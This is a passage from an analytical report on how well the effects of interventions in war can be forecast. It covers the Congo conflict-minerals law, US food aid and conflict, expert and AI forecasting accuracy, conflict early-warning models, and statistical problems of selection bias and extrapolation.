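Part of the apparent rise could come from better reporting. A new monitoring project, the Kivu Security Tracker, began in 2017, and by 2018 it was the only source for 38 percent of the violent events recorded in eastern Congo. When Rockmore and colleagues removed the events that only the tracker had reported, the effect around gold mines barely changed. The result was also significant when they ended the data at 2016, before new armed groups and shifting alliances pushed violence up across the region. The finding on battles is weaker, because it lost statistical significance once they allowed each territory to have its own trend.

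The best recent evidence in the law's favour comes from Baik and colleagues (2024), who found that violence fell around 3T mines, though it rose around gold mines. They used data from 2010 to 2019 and counted the law as starting in 2014, when companies filed their first reports. Rockmore and colleagues object that buyers had changed their behaviour years earlier, so this design mostly compares one period after the law with another. This is a strong objection, since violence around 3T mines could have fallen after 2014 just because the initial disruption was wearing off.

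### The case for the law and its status in 2026

Two years after the law passed, advocacy groups that had campaigned for it, notably the Enough Project and Global Witness, credited it with helping to cut armed groups' profits from the 3Ts by 65 percent. The Enough Project had estimated that in 2008 armed groups earned about $134 million from the 3Ts and $50 million from gold. If these figures are right, armed groups lost about $87 million a year, and their income from gold would have had to rise to $137 million to replace it. They may well have failed to replace all of it, even though the United Nations reported that some of them had turned to trading charcoal, cannabis and palm oil.

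Defenders of the law can therefore argue that the early violence was a temporary cost. Armed groups with less money would eventually lose fighters and weapons, the state would take over the areas they had controlled, and the local economy would recover. Stoop and colleagues think this is possible in theory but unlikely in Congo. The wars there are also about land and political power, and the suspension often just transferred control of mines from rebels or disloyal army units to officials and commanders closer to Kabila. The data through 2022 also weaken the argument, since the recovery should have shown up by then.

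The law has had some of the effects its sponsors wanted. GAO found that it had encouraged companies to track their minerals and raised awareness of the risk that buyers might be paying armed groups. It also served as a model for a European law, partly as an example of what to avoid. But an estimated 62 percent of the companies that investigated their supply chains in detail for their 2023 reports still could not determine where their minerals came from.

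A draft presidential order to suspend Section 1502 leaked in February 2017, but the section stayed in force. That April, after a court decision on the reporting rule, officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers the rule, said they would not recommend action against companies that filed only the shorter of two required documents. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, most companies continued to file both. Companies still had to file reports for 2025 by 1 June 2026.

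In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to repeal the requirement (FastDemocracy, *HR 7085*, 2026). In June the chairman and vice-chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cited Parker and Vadheim's findings and an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. They also argued that the rule had driven American companies out of the region and left its minerals to China.

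The studies of violence support repeal less strongly than the letter implies. They estimate what happened when the law took effect and buyers left. Repeal would be a new intervention in a country where armed groups have already moved to gold and some mines now have tracing systems. Buyers might return and miners might earn more, but armed groups might also return to tax the 3T mines. None of the studies estimates how large these effects would be.

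### Food aid and the American wheat harvest

Food aid can help sustain a war as well as feed its victims, because militias can steal it, sell it, or tax the lorries that carry it. *Is Food Aid Helpful or Harmful in Conflict-Affected Areas* (Jackson 2014) mentions Somalia and Afghanistan as places where critics have worried about this. However, it is hard to tell whether aid causes conflict, because donors send food to countries already at war.

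In *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014), Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian tried to solve this problem with data on 125 countries over 36 years. The American government used to buy wheat to support farmers' incomes. After a good harvest it had more wheat to give away, so food aid tended to rise the following year for reasons unrelated to wars abroad. Countries that received American food in most years got more of the extra wheat than countries that rarely did. Nunn and Qian tested whether conflict also rose more in the regular recipients after good harvests.

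Suppose a good harvest raises aid by 20,000 tonnes for the average regular recipient and 5,000 tonnes for the average occasional one, and the probability of civil conflict then rises by 6 percentage points in regular recipients and 1.5 points in occasional ones. Aid rose by 15,000 tonnes more in the regular recipients, and the probability of conflict rose by 4.5 points more, so the estimated effect is 0.3 points per 1,000 tonnes. This is about what Nunn and Qian found. They concluded that aid made civil conflicts more common and longer, though it did not clearly start new ones.

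The method assumes that nothing besides food aid made conflict rise more in the regular recipients than in the others when harvests were good. Christian and Barrett (2024) argue in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* that slow trends can violate this assumption. American wheat production rose during the 1970s and later declined, and conflict in the regular recipients also rose and later declined. Two series that each rise and fall once over a few decades can easily correlate by chance.

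In the example, suppose that food aid had no effect and that rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was fuelling wars mainly in the regular recipients. If the rivalry was worst in the years of good harvests, conflict could still have risen by 6 points in those countries and 1.5 points in the others. The method would again give 0.3 points for every 1,000 tonnes. Nunn and Qian controlled for changes that affected all the countries in a region in the same year, but this does not remove a trend that differs between regular and occasional recipients. Having 36 years of data does not help much either if most of the variation is one long rise and fall.

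Christian and Barrett tested this in two ways. They randomly reassigned the variation that the method relies on, which should have made the estimated effect disappear if the method worked. They also simulated data in which they knew the true effect, a persuasive test because it does not depend on anyone's opinion about food aid. An earlier version of their paper, *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, reported that the method could find that aid increased conflict even when the true effect was zero or aid reduced it.

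Christian and Barrett showed that the original estimate of American food aid's effect on conflict is unreliable, which leaves the true effect unknown. The economist Marc Bellemare overstated their critique when he summarised it as showing that the aid does not cause conflict. Aid may still have prolonged particular wars, and the critique does not weaken the reports of theft.

Believing the estimate could have done harm. It implies that 30,000 tonnes of wheat would raise a country's probability of conflict by 9 percentage points, which might persuade a government to send nothing. At 400 grams a day, a common emergency ration of cereals, that wheat would feed about 200,000 people for a year. The critique appeared in a journal ten years after Nunn and Qian's article, though a draft was available from 2017.

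### Testing the Congo studies in the same way

The studies of Section 1502 also compare trends, so they could have a similar fault. The affected territories are close together, and the law reached them all at the same time. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one large change, as with American military aid to Colombia, and anything else that happened in that part of Congo after July 2010 could distort the result. For example, the M23 rebellion, which Rwanda backed, began in North Kivu in April 2012 and would have raised violence there even without the law.

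The data in Parker and Vadheim's first version end in 2011, before the rebellion began, so the rebellion can't have affected its results. The timing is also clearer than in the food aid study. Stoop and colleagues saw no upward trend in violence just before July 2010, and afterwards violence rose in the affected territories relative to the others. It is also not obvious that a general worsening of the war would have been concentrated around gold mines. The evidence that the law increased violence near gold mines is therefore fairly good, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

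The share of the harm caused by the American law itself is harder to determine, because Kabila's suspension covered 22 of the 27 affected territories in the study by Stoop and colleagues. The early estimates therefore combine the suspension's effects with those of the boycott. The combined figure may be the right one for judging Congress's decision if Kabila acted because of the law, but it overstates the harm Congress caused if he would have acted anyway.

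### Which links an analyst could have foreseen

An analyst in July 2010 could have started by asking who would lose income. An estimate of more than 700,000 miners had been available for three years, and it was clear that most of them were civilians. The miners had few other ways to earn money. The analyst could also have compared Congo's small share of the world market with the cost of tracing minerals and predicted that many companies would leave, since they had other suppliers.

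The next step was to ask what the armed groups could turn to instead and who controlled it. Maps from before the law showed where the gold mines were and which groups taxed them. Gold was harder to trace than tin, and rival groups already held many of the gold mines, so a group that wanted one would often have to fight for it. In a 2010 report on mining in eastern Congo, written before the electronics companies stopped buying, Pöyhönen and colleagues warned that the law might have the opposite of its intended effect, "pushing people towards conflict".

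The same questions apply to a shipment of food: which armed groups control the port and the roads, what share they could take, and how they would pay their fighters without that food. The answers will differ by country, so they may be more useful to an aid agency than even a correct average across 125 countries.

Kabila's suspension would have been much harder to predict, and Stoop and colleagues write that it surprised everyone. An analyst in 2010 also could not have said whether battles near gold mines would increase by 10 percent or 100 percent. But the likely direction of the effect was clear enough that Congress could have planned support for the miners, or tried the tracing system in one province before companies had a reason to leave every province.

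## How accurately armed conflict can be forecast

To predict what an intervention would change, one has to estimate how the war would go without it. Forecasting events is easier than forecasting the effects of an action, but few forecasters have predicted even events much better than simple rules do.

### Experts against simple rules

The most cited study is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited about 280 volunteers whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Over many years he asked them about subjects such as elections, inflation and the chance of open war in Korea. A typical question offered a few possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with random guessing, with simple rules that always predicted more of the same,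 and with formal statistical models.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, summarise some 28,000 expert forecasts. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules. Statistical models did best. Qualifications, political views and access to classified information made little difference to experts' accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. "Hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible, did worse than chance. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more, beat chance and sometimes beat the simple rules, though not by much.

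The average expert in the study forecast roughly as well as chance, but this average hides the difference between hedgehogs and foxes. Many people remember the study as proof that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Chance outperformed only the hedgehogs, but some accounts say it outperformed the experts in general. *Putting political experts to the test* (2010), an essay in *Critical Review*, for example, includes random chance among the methods that outperformed the experts.

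The choice of questions also made the experts look worse than they were. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* explains that Tetlock deliberately chose difficult and controversial questions, so experts got no credit for knowing obvious things, such as that France would not invade Belgium. Tetlock had also narrowed the possible outcomes to a few sensible options, which made random guesses more likely to be right.

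Caplan's objection is a good defence of expertise in general, but it is less reassuring for a government considering intervention, because most of its questions are hard. Gardner and Tetlock think that on hard questions, extra knowledge doesn't help much beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

### Tournaments and superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, planned to use 2,400 volunteers to test ways of training forecasters and combining their answers. Most questions were about events in the following year. The project won and called the top 2 percent or so of its volunteers "superforecasters". Most of them stayed near the top in later years, so they weren't just lucky. The Long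 Now Foundation, which has hosted Tetlock as a speaker, says other people can learn their skills.

Superforecasters also get less accurate as they look further ahead, but Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that they were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were looking 100 days ahead. The book's publisher says they also outperform professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Some of that advantage may come from how the project combined its forecasts, because averaging several people's answers usually cancels out some of their errors.

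The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

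Simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. These rules would do much worse if a war broke out. The tournament's forecasters also had trouble predicting sudden change. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

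### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Some forecasts have held up for 25 years, although Tetlock has said that forecasters struggle to beat chance on questions about five years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists estimated the risk that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

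One measure of their success is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that, for a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that acquired nuclear weapons and one that did not, the forecaster rated the first as the greater risk. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same researchers. Forecasters did worse on borders, where the best score was 0.86, for forecasts five years ahead, and specialists did no better than generalists.

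The researchers think the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters may have been unusually good. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly. If a border has a 0.2 percent chance of moving each year, it has a 95 percent chance of being in the same place after 25 years. A war with a 20 percent chance of ending each year has only a 33 percent chance of still being fought after five years. Predicting "no change" is therefore reliable for decades when the question is about borders, but only for a few years at most when it is about wars.

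The AUC also measures only how well a forecaster ranks countries by risk. Suppose Pakistan is the only country on a list that later acquires nuclear weapons. A forecaster who gave Pakistan a 4 percent chance and every other country 1 percent would get a perfect score, and so would one who gave Pakistan 90 percent and the others 1 percent. The difference between 4 and 90 percent would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to act on the risk.

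### How a statistical conflict model works

Statistical models can forecast conflict in every country each month, which gives researchers many more forecasts to score. The best-known public example is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It makes monthly forecasts of the number of deaths in fighting that involves a government, both for each country and for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. Another system, ACLED (2025), predicts the number of violent events up to six months ahead.

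VIEWS is trained on records going back to 1990. For its 2023/24 prediction challenge, it gave the competing teams about 100 variables for countries and a similar number for grid squares. These cover past violence, population, geography, natural resources, climate and, to some extent, the economy. Past violence is by far the most useful. Most of the others change too slowly to help much with timing. Mountains, for example, may make rebellion easier, but they don't change from month to month. The death counts come largely from news reports, so the models miss some unreported violence.

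*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) asked for the probability of each possible death toll, for each place and month. A single number can hide the danger a government most needs to know about. For example, a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths, which would indicate a possible war, has the same average as a certainty of 10 deaths.

The main score, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers:

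CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the toll will be *x* or lower, *y* is the actual toll, and the bracket equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the squared errors in these probabilities over every value of *x*, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 100. If nobody dies, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, at each of the 100 steps from 0 to 100, so the score is 1. If 100 people die, the squared error at each step is 0.9², or 0.81, so the score is 81. A second forecaster, who says there will certainly be no deaths, scores 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. If the true chance of 100 deaths is 10 percent, the first forecaster scores 9 on average and the second scores 10, so warning of possible deaths improves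 the score only slightly.

Hegre and colleagues also tested simple rules on past data. For each year, a rule could use data only up to the previous October. The table gives the average CRPS for country-level forecasts.

| Rule | 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die anywhere | 56.84 | 120.97 | 53.54 |
| The last month on record will repeat, with some random variation | 158.16 | 131.02 | 678.96 |
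| Each country's tolls will resemble its past 12 months | 49.36 | 124.00 | 50.36 |
| Each country's tolls will resemble random months from anywhere in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 120.25 | 52.72 |

Forecasts based on the past 12 months were the most accurate overall, but in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they did worse than assuming that nobody would die anywhere. Forecasts based on the last month alone were very inaccurate in 2023, probably because October 2022 was one of the worst months of Ethiopia's Tigray war and the two sides signed a ceasefire on 2 November.

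Thirteen teams submitted forecasts to the challenge for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. In February 2025 PRIO reported that Conflictology, a simple benchmark based on recent history, was outperforming all of them in forecasts for countries and for smaller areas. Over the full year, the best team entry for the smaller areas was the method in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), which first estimates whether anyone will die in an area and then how many.

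Their model had also beaten the simple rules on most measures in tests on 2018 to 2023. Its average CRPS was about 0.436, compared with 0.449 for always predicting zero, an improvement of roughly 3 percent. The improvement was 10 to 12 percent in the first three years but less than 2 percent in 2021 and 2022, when a few places had enormous death tolls. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that even small differences in the score reflect real skill, because almost every square is at peace and any sensible forecast gets those squares right, and their simulations support this.

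### Why continuing wars are easier to forecast than new ones

The share of countries a forecaster gets right can be a poor measure of how well they predict new wars. Suppose that 25 of 200 countries are at war, and a forecaster predicts that every country will stay as it is for the next year. One war ends and two new ones begin. The forecaster is right about 197 countries, or 98.5 percent, but misses both new wars. A second forecaster predicts both new wars, but misses the end of the old one and raises false alarms about five peaceful countries, and so is right about only 194. A minister who wanted to prevent wars would surely prefer the second forecaster.

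Forecasting a year's fighting from an earlier 12 months would have failed in Ukraine for 2022 but worked for 2023. A forecast for 2022 based on the 12 months up to October 2021 would have reflected the low-level fighting in the Donbas and missed a war that killed tens of thousands of people that year. A forecast for 2023 based on the next 12 months would have included the invasion. Fighting was heavy in most of those months, so the forecast would have pointed to another year of it.

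More sophisticated models have much the same difficulty. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Late in 2025, VIEWS more than doubled its forecast of deaths in Sudan in 2026 within a month as the war there got worse, according to ReliefWeb (2025). The new forecast was still below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded in 2025.

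Models are also better at predicting where violence will happen than when. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's violence. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival model called ShapeFinder, which looks for earlier conflicts where deaths rose and fell in a similar pattern, predicted 8 such squares. One example can't show which model is better overall, but it shows that a forecast can pick the right region and still be wrong about most of the squares it picks.

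A model can have a high AUC and still make these errors. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) compares several versions of VIEWS. A basic version had an AUC of 0.63, which rose to 0.89 with conflict history and 0.92 with further social and geographic data. But the last version's average precision, which measures the share of a model's alarms that are correct as it raises more of them, was only 0.227, barely higher than the 0.225 for conflict history alone.

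Both scores can be true because violence is so rare. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the 13,110 squares in Africa and the Middle East have any recorded deaths in an average month. Suppose 52 squares will have deaths next month, and a model raises an alarm for 80 percent of those and for 5 percent of the peaceful ones. It catches 42 of the violent squares but also raises about 650 false alarms, so only 6 percent of its alarms are correct. An aid agency might accept that for a cheap precaution such as moving food closer to the area, but it would be a very poor basis for sending troops.

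The revolts of 2011 raised a similar problem for human analysts. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that analysts had known about the pressures in countries such as Tunisia and Egypt but could not always predict what would trigger a collapse. Gardner and Tetlock add that those pressures had existed for years or even decades. An analyst who warned of revolution every year would have been right in 2011, but no government could have used that warning to plan.

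### Whether strategy makes war unpredictable

In 2017, Thomas Chadefaux, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, asked whether some parts of conflict will always be unpredictable because the people who start wars behave strategically rather than following a fixed pattern. An army planning a surprise attack, for example, tries to hide its plans. The other possibility is that models may miss wars only because they need more work.

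A simple bargaining example, based on older work by other political scientists, illustrates the problem. Two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War would therefore be worth 50 on average to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. If they agree about the odds, they should be able to settle.

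If the weaker state thinks its opponent's chance of winning is only 0.35, it expects 55 from fighting and will offer no more than 45. The stronger state refuses, and they go to war. A forecaster could predict this war only by knowing that the weaker state had misjudged the odds. If the forecaster saw the mistake and said so publicly, the weaker state might correct it and make a deal. War would therefore be hardest to predict when states have the most trouble judging each other.

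This argument applies to some wars more than others. Two militias may agree about their chances and still fight because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, as happened after some of the regime changes described earlier. A forecaster who knew that both were armed and that no army could restrain them might see the danger well in advance. The argument is stronger for the exact timing of an attack than for the general risk of one.

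Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann also called for modest expectations in 2017, but more because of limits in the available evidence. Mittermaier and colleagues cite the pair's concerns that data on the causes of conflict are often poor and that changes in world politics can make old patterns misleading. A model trained on the civil wars of the 1990s, for example, would have very little data on drone warfare.

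The people who build the models accept much of this. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) acknowledge that sophisticated models still miss changes in violence and that their accuracy probably has a limit. But they found that some models predicted changes a few months ahead better than a simple baseline, and that a combination of models did better than the average model. Mittermaier and colleagues add that some of the apparent randomness may only reflect missing data, such as what the main actors want.

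This is a good reply to anyone who thinks conflict can't be predicted at all, but a less convincing one to Chadefaux, because leaders often hide their aims deliberately and better statistics won't change that. Chadefaux seems to think the effort is worthwhile, since he helped develop ShapeFinder and entered it in the VIEWS challenge.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the main public forecasting benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, draws some questions from regularly updated data, including share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's counts of violent events. Other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI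 model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. On the questions built from data, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results. This is less surprising, since computers are good at looking up past figures and calculating base rates.

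Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the 2024 forecasters would have done on newer questions, and it admits that these estimates get less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

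Evidence from Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, suggests that AI is slightly behind the top professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used Metaculus data to estimate a score of about 31 for the best AI systems in July 2026, compared with 36 for those forecasters (higher is better). The estimate extrapolates an earlier trend, so it is weaker evidence than a direct contest. Together, the two sources suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as superforecasters or a little worse.

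The market questions may also be an easier test than they seem, because forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. None reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. A system that copied the price would therefore have ranked very high without showing that it could judge a crisis that had no market.

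There is less evidence on how well AI forecasts geopolitics. Some ForecastBench questions are about conflict, but the headline scores combine them with questions on finance and other subjects. AI systems are probably at least as good as superforecasters at predicting how many battles will occur next month in a country with a long record of them. But matching superforecasters on the whole benchmark does not show that AI systems can match them on whether a peaceful country will be at war next year. Such wars are rare, so it would take many years of questions to find out. AI can read far more news than any person, but leaders who hide a planned attack from other governments also hide it from AI.

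### Forecasts and the effects of actions

None of these tests measures how well anyone can forecast the effect of an action. *Putting political experts to the test* points out that Tetlock did not try to judge experts on the effects of public policies. The VIEWS challenge and ForecastBench score forecasts only against what happened under the policies governments followed. The linked questions on Metaculus come closer, but one question in each pair always goes unscored.

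A model can also forecast well using facts that an intervener can't change. Last year's death toll is the best predictor of this year's, but no government can change it. The toll may predict well because it reflects factors such as how many people have weapons and how strong the army is. A foreign government could affect some of those factors, but the model does not show what would happen if it did.

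Some uses of conflict forecasts don't require knowing what would stop the violence. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual project report, describes work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a fund that would release money before a food crisis, based on forecasts of where violence is likely. The British, German and Canadian governments also use VIEWS in their planning, but rarely tell its researchers how.

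If one of those governments used a warning to prevent a war, the forecast would be a self-defeating prediction and would score worse than if the government had ignored it. If a model gives a 70 percent chance of war and diplomats then settle the dispute, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49. It would have been 0.09 if the war had gone ahead.

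## Why the effect of an action is harder to forecast than an event

If diplomats settle a dispute and no war follows, they may have prevented a war, or there might not have been one anyway. Both cases look the same afterwards, so nobody can be sure what effect the diplomacy had.

### Why forecasters learn so little about effects

People can get better at forecasting events because they find out whether they were right, which rarely happens when they forecast the effect of an action. The two advisers described at the start, for example, disagreed only about what would have happened under the option that was not chosen.

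Comparing wars with and without intervention would help, but it requires many wars. Suppose intervention lowers the chance that fighting recurs from 60 to 45 percent, and governments decide where to intervene by tossing a coin, so that the two groups of wars are alike on average. Researchers would still need about 170 wars in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A well-known dataset of civil wars since the Second World War contains only 124 wars in total.

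The errors in an adviser's two conditional forecasts can also add up. If each forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are unrelated, the difference between the forecasts is typically off by about 14 points, which is nearly as large as the effect in the example.

But the errors in the two forecasts are often related, and then they partly cancel. Suppose the true chance of a long war is 0.40 with troops and 0.55 without, and an adviser says 0.70 and 0.85. Both forecasts are too high by 0.30, but the adviser is exactly right that troops lower the chance by 0.15. Similarly, someone may have little idea how many people a war will kill and still know that opening a road for food convoys will lower the number. So effects are not harder to forecast in every respect, though it is much harder to find out who is good at forecasting them.

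### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Governments don't choose at random which wars to enter, and their choices can make intervention look harmful when it helps. Suppose some wars are hard and others are easy. In hard wars, fighting recurs in 60 percent of cases without intervention and 45 percent with it. In easy wars, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Intervention helps in both, but outsiders mostly enter hard wars, which make up 80 of their 100 interventions and only 20 of the 100 wars they leave alone. Overall, fighting recurs in 38 percent of the wars with intervention and 28 percent of those without, so intervention appears to make recurrence more likely.

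| | Wars with intervention | Fighting recurs | Wars left alone | Fighting recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard wars | 80 | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| Easy wars | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| All wars | 100 | 38 | 100 | 28 |

Fighting recurs in 38 percent of the wars with intervention and 28 percent of the others, so an analyst who looked only at these rates would think intervention had caused 10 recurrences in the 100 wars where outsiders intervened. The right comparison is with what would have happened in those same wars if the outsiders had stayed away. Fighting would have recurred in 48 of the hard wars and 4 of the easy ones, or 52 in all, so intervention prevented 14 recurrences.

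The bias can also exaggerate the benefit of intervention. If outsiders preferred easy wars in the same proportions, the raw rates would be 17 percent with intervention and 52 percent without. Intervention would seem to lower the risk by 35 percentage points, about three times its real effect in those wars.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing hard wars with hard wars and easy ones with easy ones if they can tell them apart, but a rough classification may not be enough. Suppose that, in the original example, they classify 80 percent of the wars in each group correctly. Among the wars they call hard, fighting recurs in 43 percent of those with intervention and 40 percent of those without. Among the wars they call easy, the figures are 28 and 22 percent. Intervention still looks harmful in both categories, even though the researchers have controlled for the right variable and measured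 it fairly well.

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect in one group of wars may not hold for another. Intervention lowers the risk by an average of 14 points in the wars outsiders chose to enter, but it would lower it by only 11 points in the wars they left alone, because more of those are easy. A government considering more interventions needs the second figure, but the record of past interventions is a better guide to the first.

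### Questions too far from the data

Sometimes no past case is comparable. A statistical model will still produce an answer, but King and Zeng (2007) argue in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* that the answer then comes mostly from the model's assumptions. If a model finds that each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income, it also implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000, and the calculation gives no sign that 50 years is far outside the data. A straight line and a curve may fit the same data almost equally well and still give very different answers just outside it. The usual margins of error leave out this difference because they are calculated as if the chosen model were right.

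King and Zeng offer a test that doesn't require running other models. With one variable, such as the length of a war, the test is whether the counterfactual lies between the shortest and longest wars in the data. With two variables, each war can be pictured as a nail in a cork board, with a rubber band stretched around all the nails. A counterfactual inside the band requires interpolation, or filling a gap between known cases, while one outside it requires extrapolation, which is usually much riskier. Mathematicians call the area inside the band the convex hull, and the test works with any number of variables.

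They also measure how far a counterfactual is from each case. For every variable, they divide the difference between the two by the variable's range in the data, then average the results. If length and income are the only variables, two wars that differ by 10 percent of the range in length and 30 percent of the range in income are 0.20 apart. They count a case as nearby if its distance from the counterfactual is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of cases.

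The results often match common sense. The question of what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 fails the test, but the same question about Poland in 1990 passes because some autocracies resembled Poland in the other measured respects.

King and Zeng then applied the test to Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's 2000 study of 124 civil wars. Doyle and Sambanis had found that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with a "multidimensional" United Nations mission, which also worked on areas such as elections, economic rebuilding and institutional reform. Only seven wars had such a mission. Estimating its effect requires predicting what would have happened in each war if the UN had made the opposite choice. Doyle and Sambanis's main model used 122 of the wars, and all 122 of these counterfactuals lay outside the hull. On average, only 1.3 percent of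 the wars in the data were near any given counterfactual. For example, all seven wars with missions had a signed peace treaty, compared with only about a fifth of the others, so the data had no example of a mission without a treaty.

To show why this matters, King and Zeng changed one assumption. The original model multiplied the odds of success by 23 whether a war had lasted one year or ten. They let the multiplier depend on the war's length in months, *m*, and estimated it as

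*e*^(0.262 + 0.037*m*)

This gives a multiplier of about 2 after a one-year war, 12 after five years and 110 after ten. If a war has a 20 percent chance of lasting peace without a mission, a mission raises the chance to 85 percent in the original model. In the altered model, it raises the chance to 34 percent if the war lasted a year and 96 percent if it lasted ten.

Both models fit the actual wars almost equally well. But in the original model the UN does the most good after short wars, while in the altered model it does little good after short wars and the most after wars of about ten years. A UN official deciding where to send the next mission would reach opposite conclusions depending on the model used, and King and Zeng don't claim that either model is the right one.

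Sambanis and Doyle replied in the same journal with *No Easy Choices*. They denied that the two models had opposite implications for policy. They also stood by their conclusions because they had studied the cases, visited the countries and talked to policymakers. Their most general objection was that the test is bound to fail in small datasets, so no counterfactual could pass with 122 wars and 11 variables. King and Zeng answered in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* with an artificial dataset of the same size in which every counterfactual passed. They also drew 122 random observations from a real experiment, and 79 percent of the counterfactuals passed.

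Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, ran the test on simulated data where they thought extrapolation posed no danger. The test often indicated a danger anyway, especially when there were few cases per variable, and they concluded that it was too severe for much of political science. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accepted that the test may be too cautious for researchers who already know the correct form of the model, but said that researchers hardly ever do. They also explained why having many variables makes comparison difficult. Ten variables, each divided into ten bands, make ten billion combinations, so a thousand cases leave nearly all of them empty.

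King and Zeng have the stronger case about what the data could show. If the test fails because there are few wars and many variables, then few wars closely resemble each other, which is the problem King and Zeng describe. The objection does show that studies in this field often fail the test, so a researcher who refused to say anything after failing it would rarely say anything about war. A failed test also doesn't show that peacekeeping is useless. King and Zeng take no position on whether Doyle and Sambanis's knowledge of the cases should outweigh the weakness of the statistics.

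Forecasters can try to improve an estimate of an intervention's effect by collecting more cases similar to the proposed intervention, using theory to choose between models, or asking about an intervention closer to those in the data. A government planning something that no state has tried in a similar country can't easily collect more cases or change the question, so its forecast will depend on a theory of how that country works.

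### Testing researchers on simulated societies

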